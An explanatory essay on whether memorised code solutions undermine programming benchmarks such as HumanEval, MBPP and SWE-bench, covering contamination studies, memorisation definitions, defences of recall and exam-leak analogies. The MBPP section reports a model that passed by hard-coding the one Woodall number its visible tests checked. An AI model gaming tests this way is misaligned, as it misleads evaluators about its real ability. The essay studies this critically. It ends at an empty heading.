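# Memorised Programming Solutions That Pass Tests: Do They Make a Benchmark Invalid?

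## How programming tests score a model, and what counts as memorised code

A programming benchmark is a fixed set of coding tasks with a scoring rule. Language models are the systems inside coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and their developers use benchmarks to measure them and compare them with other models. Developers usually run a model's code against tests and report the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which every test passes. Language models learn to program from huge collections of code and text, much of it public, and the solutions to many benchmark tasks are public too. A model may therefore answer a task with a solution from its training data. Some people find this harmless because the code works, while others think it inflates the score and hides weak reasoning. They disagree partly because they use "memorised" to mean several different things.

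Adding up the even numbers in a list is a small task that shows the problem. One line of Python does it, `sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)`. `x % 2` is the remainder when x is divided by two, so the line keeps the numbers with no remainder and adds them. For the list [3, 4, 6], it drops the 3 and returns 10. A test runs the line on [3, 4, 6] and checks that the result is 10.

### Writing one function

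*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a real benchmark of this simpler kind, with 164 tasks that people at OpenAI wrote by hand. Each task gives the model the opening line of a Python function, with its name and inputs, and a docstring, a short description inside the code that often includes an example or two. The model has to write the rest. A program then runs the finished function on a separate set of tests, 7.7 per task on average. One task, which resembles the even-numbers example, asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12 (Python counts positions from zero). Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, had a 0.17 probability of passing that task in a single attempt.

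Earlier work had often scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, the human-written answer stored with the task. Chen and colleagues rejected this because many different programs can do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They also pointed out that programmers judge code by running tests. These are good reasons, but scoring by tests alone discards any evidence the wording might have given about where the answer came from.

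Models usually generate code with some randomness, so one attempt may pass where the next fails. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. They draw n attempts per task, count the c attempts that pass, and average this quantity over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. If a model makes ten attempts at the even-numbers task and three pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The choice of k can change the score a lot. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per task, and 70.2% when one passing attempt out of a hundred was enough.

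The other standard set of short tasks is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google assembled it with the help of crowdworkers and described it in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Most of its 974 tasks are described in a single sentence, and the median reference solution is five lines long. Each task comes with three tests, all of which the model sees in its instructions. Very occasionally a model exploited this. When asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), the model wrote code that returned true only for 383, the one Woodall number in the tests.

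### Repairing a repository

Programmers mostly change large bodies of existing code and seldom write isolated five-line functions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from such changes. They used GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code in repositories, users report bugs as "issues", and contributors propose fixes as "pull requests". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each contributor's fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

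For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, which is a list of edits. The model's instructions don't include the original human fix, called the gold patch, which changes 33 lines on average. A program then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, so they check that the model's patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests in both groups pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

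Some of those failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI and the original team published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that passed the screening. Scores on this subset became standard in announcements of new models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that about 90% of the subset's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

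OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The percentages alone don't show how much of the rise came from better code repair and how much from exposure, the presence of the tasks or their solutions in the training data.

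### How solutions reach the training data

Every gold patch in SWE-bench was public before the benchmark existed, because the project's maintainers had already merged it. Half of the issues in the Verified subset date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain note that open training datasets include GitHub issues and pull requests. On the day it released the subset, OpenAI wrote that large models were likely to be contaminated on these tasks.

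HumanEval started out cleaner. Chen and colleagues had its tasks written by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing problems, including more than ten repositories of answers to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Publishing the tasks removed much of that protection. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for the text of every HumanEval task. They found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were plain copies of the benchmark.

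Models can also memorise solutions from forum answers and tutorials. The models that Austin and colleagues tested were trained on 13.8 million web documents containing both code and text, including pages from question-and-answer sites. The crowdworkers who wrote MBPP were allowed to look things up online, so a reference solution and a model's answer may both come from the same forum post.

Synthetic data makes leakage harder to trace. Developers often train one model on tasks and solutions that another generated. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with evol-instruct, a popular set of 110,000 generated tasks, and found many near-copies. One repeats a HumanEval task about building a pile of stones in n levels and adds a single option. A benchmark can also leak when people use it to test a commercial model, because they send the tasks to the model's owner, who may later train on a sample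 of what users sent. Matton and colleagues gave a commercial system the first half of a HumanEval description, which said only that the task was to check something about a string. The system supplied the missing half, which it would be very unlikely to guess: a string is "happy" if it has at least three letters and no letter repeats within any three in a row.

How much exposure a study finds depends heavily on what it counts as a copy. Austin and colleagues looked for matching lines of code and found that only 3.3% of MBPP tasks had more than half of their reference lines anywhere in the training data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) compared both text and meaning. According to Matton and colleagues, it found 12.2% of HumanEval in The Pile and 18.9% in The Stack, two open training collections. *Soft Contamination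 Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, all of which is public, for passages that pose the same task as a benchmark item, or a more general one, or that supply the key idea for solving it. It found a match for all of MBPP and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems, even though it sampled only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training.

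These numbers come from different collections, so they do not form a trend. Most of the gap between 3.3% and 100% for the same benchmark probably reflects the looser definition. The usual filters work on text, and they miss most of the looser matches. Together, the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 10.87% of the matches for Codeforces and 0.57% for MBPP.

### Degrees of likeness

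Memorisation describes what a model does with the solutions it was exposed to in training. In the plainest form, verbatim memorisation, the output repeats a training solution character for character. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, start from that definition, then widen their search with categories from research on code clones. A type 1 clone differs from the original only in spacing and comments. A type 2 clone may also have new names or constants, as when `sum(x for x in values if x % 2 == 0)` becomes `sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)`. A type 3 clone has whole statements added, removed or altered. Output this close to the training text, but not identical to it, is near-verbatim.

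In functional memorisation, the model reproduces the logic of a training program in different wording. For summing even numbers, the functional equivalent might be a loop that starts a total at zero and adds each number in the list that divides by two. Spiesberger and colleagues give the example of flattening a nested list. MBPP's reference solution uses a stack and reverses the result at the end, while the matching function in Olmo's training data calls itself on each inner list. A text search would not match these two programs. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) therefore define similarity by behaviour. They run both programs on the same inputs and compare everything the programs return or change.

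### Why likeness is not proof

A close match is not necessarily memorised code, because there are often few ways to write a short correct program. Pang and Vahid (2023), in *Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs*, describe an exercise in which about 300 beginners had to count down from a number until its two digits matched. A similarity checker rated 490 pairs of submissions above 9 out of 10. Some students had surely copied, but the instructors usually could not tell which, because students working independently often write the same few lines. The next time the instructors ran the course, they also required the program to print the distance between the first and last number. The number of suspicious pairs fell to 103, even though the class was larger.

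GitHub (2021) found the same ambiguity in Copilot. Out of 453,780 Python suggestions made to its own staff, an automatic filter picked out 473 that shared a long run of code with the training data, or 185 after repeats were removed. One engineer, with some help from colleagues, judged only 41 of these to be recitation. The other 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the ordinary way of doing something with "very few natural degrees of freedom". GitHub published the cases so that others could disagree with the engineer's judgement.

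Even a long exact match does not prove that a model was trained on that passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because near-copies remained in the data or the text followed a pattern, such as counting, that any competent model would continue. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced this to about 1%. The models were fairly small and the passages short, so the 40% figure should not be assumed to apply to benchmark code.

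### The counterfactual definition

What separates memory from coincidence is what would have happened otherwise. A model has memorised a solution if it produces that solution after training on it, and an otherwise equal model trained without it does not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, put this as a difference between two averages:

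$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \text{ not in training}]$$

Here x is a training example and M is how well a model reproduces it. To estimate the two averages, the researchers trained 400 models for each collection of text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models that had seen x with those that had not. An oddly formatted press release in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice with many near-identical versions scored 0.04, because models that had not seen it had learned the wording from the other versions.

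That second result can mislead anyone who applies the definition to benchmarks. If a HumanEval solution appears in a hundred repositories, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, and the score would suggest that the model had memorised nothing. A fair comparison has to withhold every copy and close paraphrase. Such retraining costs too much for large models, so Meeus and colleagues use approximations, such as an earlier version of the same model from before it was trained on that code.

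The definition also leaves room for reuse, which means applying known idioms, library calls or algorithms where they fit the task. If every copy of the even-numbers line were removed from the training data, a good model would very probably still write it, because the data would still contain `sum` and `% 2 == 0` in many other programs. Writing that line is therefore reuse, even if the output exactly matches a training file. The completed "happy" string is a much better candidate for memorisation, since a model that hadn't been trained on the task would be unlikely to produce that rule.

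The score doesn't show how a model produced its code. Suppose two models both answer the even-numbers task with `sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)`. One would have failed if it hadn't seen this exact task solved, while the other has never seen the task and put the line together from parts. The test runs each answer on [3, 4, 6], gets 10 both times, and records two passes. Testing on more lists would not distinguish the models, because identical code gives identical results.

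Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a claim based on a score. A pass rate can be accurate and still be weak support for a claim about, for example, bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The question is whether a benchmark loses its validity when some of the passes come from memorised solutions.

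## The case that recalled code which works is harmless

Someone who asks a coding assistant for a function usually wants a function that works, and has little reason to care whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Applied to benchmarks, the same thought becomes an argument that a memorised solution should count like any other:

1. A programming task asks for code that behaves in a specified way.
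2. The tests check whether the code behaves in that way.
3. Recalled code that passes the tests behaves in that way.
4. So the model has done the task.
5. So the model has earned the pass, and the pass belongs in its score.

Few researchers argue that recalled code which works is harmless in a benchmark. Most who defend memorisation are discussing practical use, where somebody needs the code, or learning theory, where memorisation can make a model more accurate. The case presented here is therefore partly reconstructed from arguments about those other subjects.

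### How well the premises hold

HumanEval already relies on the first two premises. Chen and colleagues compared its scoring to test-driven development, in which programmers write tests from the requirements before writing any code, and consider the work finished when the tests pass. Few organisations go that far, but most expect new code to pass tests before they merge it. Tests can miss errors, but a weak test lets through bad code whether or not it was recalled.

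The third premise needs the words "that passes the tests", because recalled code often fails them. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 recent models written specifications based on 186 open-source projects and asked them to build each project from an empty folder, without internet access. To look for memorised code, it split each model's output into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (the words and symbols of a program) and counted how many also occur in the original project. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, more than half of the runs matched on 24 to 30 of the tasks, and the closest match was above 98%.

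Yet these models passed the heavily matching tasks about as often as the others. The differences were −0.6, +5.3 and +9.6 percentage points, and with so few tasks, ten points is only two or three projects. One reason may be that the measure is the share of the model's code that came from the original, which can be high even when the model reproduced only part of the original. A model that copies most of a project accurately can still fail by leaving out one component, because every test has to pass.

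### Programmers reuse code too

Suppose a programmer has to find a name in a sorted list of a million names. The standard method, binary search, checks the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats, which takes about 20 steps. Most programmers learned this from a book or a course. A programmer who writes it from memory will probably finish sooner and make fewer mistakes than one who reinvents it.

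Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* that a benchmark that marked models down for similarity would penalise useful knowledge, because correct programs often share library calls, idioms, textbook algorithms and boilerplate (standard code that many programs need). They call memorisation "harmful" only when a model solves a task and then fails a changed version of it while still writing something close to the old solution. A model that does equally well on the changed tasks gets a harm score of zero on their measure, however familiar its code looks.

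This is a strong reason not to penalise similarity, but a weaker reason to count memorised answers to a benchmark's own tasks, because most of the examples are reuse, meaning code that a model would write even if it had never seen the task. A defender could reply that the two differ only in degree, since binary search was also once a specific answer to a specific problem. But binary search helps with far more tasks than remembering HumanEval's rule for "happy" strings, which helps with only one.

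### Memory as a cache

Static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it, often cache results so that they don't have to compute them again. Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021), in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, suggest that memorisation can play a similar role when a model's inputs are repetitive and the task mostly depends on how closely those inputs resemble the training data.

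A cached result is correct if it was right when it was stored and the new question matches the old one in every way that matters. When a benchmark task has appeared in training, the question is the same and the tests check the recalled code, so working out the solution again would not improve the code.

The comparison takes up a few lines of a paper that mostly treats memorisation as a danger. Rabin and colleagues trained models on data with random labels, and some learned these almost as easily as the real ones. They advise against memorisation where the data is noisy or confidential, or where new inputs differ too much from the training set. In their example of a bad retrieval, an open-source completion model received the first line of a function called `multiply(x, y)` and continued with `return x + y`, some loosely related code and the beginning of an English sentence.

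A test would catch that mistake, but not a cache that holds little besides the benchmark's answers, because a correct cached answer is no evidence about questions outside the cache.

### Why it can pay to memorise rare examples

Learning theory provides the most rigorous defence of memorisation. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, with some kinds of data, a model must memorise to be as accurate as possible on new cases. He wanted to explain a puzzle about classifiers, which assign labels to things such as photographs. They typically match the given label on 95–100% of their training examples, including outliers and mislabelled ones, but often on only 50–80% of new examples.

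His explanation starts from the make-up of real data. A category such as "bird" covers many kinds of picture, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will therefore contain many kinds exactly once. If the other examples give no clue to the label of one of these pictures, the model can only get it right by memorising it.

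The value of memorising a one-off example depends on how often its kind will come up again. Some one-offs are oddities that will hardly ever recur, so memorising them gains almost nothing. Others belong to kinds that make up roughly one in n of all cases, where n is the size of the training set, and these will recur now and then. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the model does best by memorising every one-off.

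Feldman also worked out what it costs not to:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-offs the model gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that it appears exactly once in n examples. The fraction is therefore the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared once. A model that gets such a kind wrong will repeat the mistake at that rate.

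His numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are then the only one of their kind. Each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error rate, or about one error in every 106,000 new cases. Getting all 8,500 wrong therefore adds errors on about 8% of new cases. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that guessed would get a tenth of them right, which reduces the loss to about 7 percentage points. That is large compared with the best possible error in this example, which is about 15%.

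In this simple version, a new case of a known kind exactly repeats the old one. For real pictures or programs, the argument also requires that memorising one example improves the model's answers on others of the same kind, a condition Feldman calls coupling. He proved that this holds for some simple classifiers and thought it likely for neural networks.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on images. They trained 2,000 models on random portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared models trained with a given photograph to models trained without it. For about 32% of the photographs, training on the photograph raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these from the training data lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 points, while removing the same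 number at random lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also found 1,462 test photographs on which accuracy depended heavily on particular memorised training photographs, and for 1,298 of these it depended on just one.

In code, the one-offs might be rare library functions or obsolete file formats. A model that memorised the only example it saw of how to read such a format could help the next person who needs to. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a linear model that has seen several rare features only once each, in separate examples, can often handle a new case that contains all of them. Small image networks showed the same ability when they processed each image separately before combining the results, but did much worse when they processed all the images at once. This is encouraging for code, because programs are also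 combinations of parts, but the experiments used only handwritten characters.

Feldman's theorem is about labels, whereas a model that memorises a solution retains a whole program. In *When is memorization of irrelevant training data necessary for high-accuracy learning?* (2020), Brown, Bun and colleagues extended the idea to entire examples. They showed that for some kinds of data, a near-optimal model has to retain information about all of an example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary training data.

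Even if all of Feldman's argument carries over, it shows that memorising training examples can make a model better, but it doesn't show that the model's score on those examples is a fair measure of its ability. Feldman measures success by accuracy on new examples, while a benchmark whose tasks were in the training data measures accuracy on examples the model has already seen. He also showed that a model's average memorisation equals, in expectation, the gap between these two accuracies. If a model gets 95% of its training examples right and 70% of new ones, its average memorisation is 25 points, which is also how much its training score overstates its accuracy on new examples.

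Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, separated these effects in an experiment on question-answering benchmarks. They regard some memorisation as necessary, for example to reproduce dosage instructions exactly. For each of five benchmarks, they added 50 questions and answers to the training data of several language models and held back another 950. They then trained versions of each model that differed only in how strongly the training pushed them to memorise. As that pressure increased, accuracy on the 50 questions rose, by about 20 points on average for the largest model, while accuracy on the other 950 hardly changed. A defender can fairly say that the extra memorisation did no damage, but it didn't help with the unseen questions either, so the higher score on the seen ones didn't show that the model had become more capable.

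### What Copilot recited

Another defence is that models mostly reproduce code that everybody uses anyway. The best-known evidence is GitHub's 2021 study, in which an engineer identified 41 recitations among Copilot's Python suggestions to nearly 300 employees who used it in their daily work. The automatic filter picked out only overlaps of at least 60 "words" (about six average lines of code), counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word.

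Recitations came up about once for every ten weeks an employee used Copilot for Python. GitHub concluded that the recited code was mostly "code that everybody quotes". All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In the most extreme case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence that appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Recitation was most likely near the top of a file, where Copilot had little context.

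The study is a poor guide to benchmarks. A typical MBPP solution is five lines long and would probably have fallen below the 60-word threshold, and a text comparison misses solutions that the model has reworded. A later paper, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), reports that code models memorise not only frequent snippets but also complex, uncommon and even unique ones. The near-copies that Ding and colleagues found are also much more than familiar snippets, since almost all of a model's code for a project matched the original.

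Another problem with the defence is that the number of copies of a piece of code doesn't show that programmers need it. Matton and colleagues found the typical HumanEval task on GitHub 99 times, close to the range of 100 to 1,000 files in which Copilot's recitations were most frequent. By that standard, HumanEval solutions are common code too. But people copied HumanEval largely because it is a benchmark, whereas they copied the GNU licence because their projects needed a licence.

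### Is recall real programming?

A defender would argue that a person who wants working code loses nothing when a model recalls it, even if some people feel that the model hasn't really programmed anything. If one model remembers a function and another works it out, and both write the same text, the two functions run at the same speed and have the same bugs. A person who types out binary search from memory is programming, and so is someone who reuses a fix they learned from a colleague last week. Experienced programmers are faster than beginners largely because they know many solutions.

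The defender could add that it is hard to define working something out afresh. A model that has never seen a task still builds its answer from functions, idioms and patterns it learned in training, and people also draw on code they remember. A rule against any use of memory would therefore disqualify every program. The objector would have to set a limit on how large a remembered piece may be, and any limit would look arbitrary.

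This seems right as an account of what the code is worth. Recall does cause some problems that don't show up when the code runs. The engineer at GitHub wanted to know when Copilot was reproducing existing code, so as to credit the original authors or decide not to use their code, and GitHub planned a feature to show users where matching code came from. That is a reason to label recalled code, but it doesn't affect whether the code works.

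### From one program to the model

The argument starts from a single piece of code that works and ends with the conclusion that the model has done the task. Once that pass counts towards a benchmark score, the argument is about the model, because people use scores to judge what a model can do.

In everyday use, a user who wanted a function and now has one doesn't need to infer how the model would do on other tasks. In a benchmark, the passes matter only as evidence about other tasks. Every HumanEval task came with a working solution, so an evaluator who has run the tests has no further use for the model's versions.

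"Earned" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the model's code met the requirements, which the premises establish. It can also mean that the pass is good evidence about other tasks, which requires the model to do about as well on similar tasks it hasn't seen. None of the premises is about unseen tasks, so a defender who wants the stronger conclusion has to argue for it separately.

When Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, they judged each program only by whether it passed its tests, but they wrote new tasks to avoid ones with public solutions. They would not have needed new tasks if a pass from memory were as informative as any other.

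A defender may still reject unseen tasks as the standard. Models also use what they have memorised in real work, so if people often ask for things that resemble the training data, a test of only new tasks would underrate a model that remembers a lot. This is probably the defender's best reply, but it depends on how often people make such requests, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

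## The case that recalled solutions make scores misleading

The bugs in SWE-bench have already been fixed, so a pass matters only as evidence of whether a model can fix bugs that are still open. Critics give two reasons why a pass from a recalled solution may be weak evidence. The sampling argument is that a model that has already seen the benchmark tasks solved will do better on them than on the unsolved tasks they are meant to represent. The process argument is that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so recall can hide an inability to reason.

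### Why a familiar sample misleads

When a model has already seen a benchmark's tasks, the tests still record correctly which ones it solved, but those tasks no longer represent the ones it hasn't seen. A poll can fail in the same way. If a pollster interviews about a thousand people to predict how a country will vote, and one party gets the list and sends a canvasser to each of them, the poll will still record correctly how those people intend to vote, but it will be a poor guide to everybody else.

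When OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it compared training a model on the benchmark's tasks to giving students the problems and solutions before a test. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that benchmarks are proxies for ability "in the wild", and that contamination stops them from working as proxies.

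### What leaked questions do to exam scores

Exam boards have had this problem for much longer than AI companies. Testing researchers call it item preknowledge, meaning that a candidate has seen some of the questions before the exam.

In 2002, it emerged that candidates in East Asia had been memorising questions from the GRE, an exam for entry to American graduate schools, and posting them on websites. According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), the average verbal score rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. More than 40 other countries showed nothing suspicious. In CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, a graduate adviser at the University of Texas said that every year someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English. The leak also hurt honest candidates, because admissions staff couldn't tell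 whose high scores were real. Similarly, a developer that keeps benchmark tasks out of its training data is at a disadvantage, because the lower score makes its model look weaker.

Nobody knew how many GRE candidates had cheated, so the rise in the averages doesn't show how much the leak helped each of them. *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data* (Toton and Maynes, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which 93 undergraduates took a retired 25-question GRE maths test. Beforehand, 30 of the students had up to 20 minutes to study 12 of the questions with the correct answers marked, another 30 studied the same 12 without answers, and 33 saw nothing. Those who had seen the answers got 11.33 of the 12 right on average, compared with 7.67 for those who had seen nothing. On the other 13 questions, the students who had studied did not do significantly better than those who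 hadn't.

How far a partly leaked test overstates ability depends on two quantities. The exposure share is the fraction of tasks the candidate has seen, and the recall advantage is the difference that having seen them makes to the pass rate:

$$\text{overstatement} = \text{exposure share} \times \text{recall advantage}$$

In the experiment, the exposure share was 12/25, or 48%, and the recall advantage was about 31 percentage points, so the leak added about 15 points (48% of 31) to the total score. By the same calculation, a model that solves 50% of new tasks and 90% of those it has seen will score 70% if it has seen half the benchmark, which is 20 points higher than it would score on new tasks alone.

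Leaked tasks can make strong and weak candidates look alike, even when the leak reaches everyone. In the experiment, scores on the 12 questions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.41 among students who hadn't seen them, but only 1.12 among those who had studied the answers, because nearly everyone in that group got nearly everything right. This gives some reason to doubt the argument that if every model has seen the tasks, the scores will all be too high but the ranking will still be right.

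### When exposure hardly helps

Having seen a question before sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) examined 988 candidates who took the American certification exam in family medicine twice in one year, with 99 questions appearing both times. On the second attempt, they did 0.029 logits better on the repeated questions than on the new ones. For a question that a candidate has an even chance of getting right, that is less than one percentage point. Answers to about 15% of the repeated questions went from wrong to right, but 11% went from right to wrong, so guessing probably explains most of the changes.

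These candidates had seen the questions in an exam, presumably without learning the answers. The students who studied GRE questions without answers also gained much less than the others, averaging 8.57 out of 12. Toton and Maynes mention an earlier experiment that found no significant benefit for students who prepared from notes that previous candidates had written from memory. Exposure seems to help most when it includes accurate answers.

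Models have often been trained on the solutions to HumanEval and SWE-bench, because those solutions are public. Recall could therefore plausibly raise their scores by a sizeable amount, but only experiments on models can show how much.

The sampling argument would also fail if real work repeated the training data as often as the benchmark does.

### Right answers without reasoning

Unlike the sampling argument, the process argument depends on a view of what happens inside a model. Philosophers were discussing a version of it long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass for intelligent in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers first write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that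 begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always has a sensible reply, because its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. He compared it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters choose all his moves. On this view, when a model repeats a stored patch, the programmer who fixed the bug did the thinking.

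Block argued that his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence, even if nobody could build it. He considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A table for a benchmark would be easy to build, because a benchmark's questions are always the same. A table with 164 rows would score 100% on HumanEval, and all the gold patches in SWE-bench come to about 76,000 changed lines, which would fit easily on a phone. Language models clearly do more than look things up in a table, but Block also described a hybrid that combined a fairly small table with a bag of tricks, which is closer to what critics suspect.

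Exams are a better test of people than of models, partly because people find memorising hard. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and that examiners write questions to catch those misunderstandings. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if it misunderstands in the same ways. Someone who can repair a hundred bugs in Django almost certainly understands it, because learning how Django works is easier for a person than memorising a hundred patches, whereas memorising them may be easier for a model.

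Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, apply the process argument to today's benchmarks. They define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the last, and which stops when it reaches its goal:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \qquad s_t = f_t(s_{t-1}), \qquad \text{stop at the first } t \text{ where } H(x, s_t) = 1$$

Here x is the problem, s is what the model has worked out so far, f is the next step, and H checks whether the goal has been reached. Debugging fits this description well. A programmer runs the failing test, reads the error, opens the file it points to and follows up on what they find, without knowing how many steps it will take.

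Nwadike and colleagues contrast reasoning with memorisation, by which they mean retrieving text almost word for word. They also describe "comprehension", in which a model answers from learned associations. Comprehension survives rewording but involves no search, so it would probably include functional memorisation, where the model repeats a program's logic in new words. In their example, a model that has seen three school maths problems of one type may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one out of habit.

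Since memorisation, comprehension and reasoning can all produce the same answer, Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to examine the intermediate steps a model writes down. Evaluators would check whether the steps are correct and whether changing one changes the answer. Critics object that these steps may not reflect how the model got its answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens and treat it as something to measure and improve.

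### Does the process matter to anyone?

There is a respectable philosophical case for not caring how a model produced working code. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language in all the essential ways would have as good a claim as a human to know it, however different its mechanism. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

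For coding assistants this seems largely right. If two models would write equally good code for every task anyone might set, a user has no practical reason to prefer the one that reasons. But a short benchmark doesn't establish that they would. Unlike Block's machine, which has an answer to everything, a table of HumanEval solutions covers only the benchmark's 164 problems. The process argument matters in practice because how a model reached its answers may predict failures that the benchmark doesn't reveal.

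### Remembering and understanding at once

A harder objection for the critic to answer is that a model may remember a solution and also be able to derive it. In that case, recall saves effort but doesn't hide an inability to solve the problem.

American pilot exams are a good test of this reply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had published its exam questions since the mid-1980s, including all 915 for the private pilot's licence, and some candidates had plainly memorised them. One question about planning a descent took candidates over three minutes on average, but one candidate answered it in five seconds. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that such times prove only that candidates remembered the questions. They might have learned the material properly and then memorised the answers to finish the exam faster.

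The researchers recruited 48 student pilots who had just taken the exam and gave them a mixture of original and altered questions. Shuffling the answers or rewording the questions had no effect on scores. Changing the data in questions that called for a calculation or chart reading cut the average from 87.9% to 73.8%. Replacing questions with new ones about the same concepts cut it from 87.5% to 64.6%. Guessing among three options would have given the students about 33%, so they had evidently learned more than which letter to tick, but they knew less than the exam suggested.

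The new questions may have been harder, although three flight instructors had agreed that they weren't. A fall in scores on new questions is evidence of memorisation only if they are as easy as the old ones. After a later change to the exams, the pilots' association AOPA reported that the pass rate on one exam for future flight instructors had fallen from 86% to 43%, and it joined other groups in reviewing the new questions. Goyer (2011) complained in *Flying* that many new questions in the FAA's exams were hard to get right even for people who knew the subject. The FAA withdrew six of the questions for future instructors.

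### Why one argument can hold without the other

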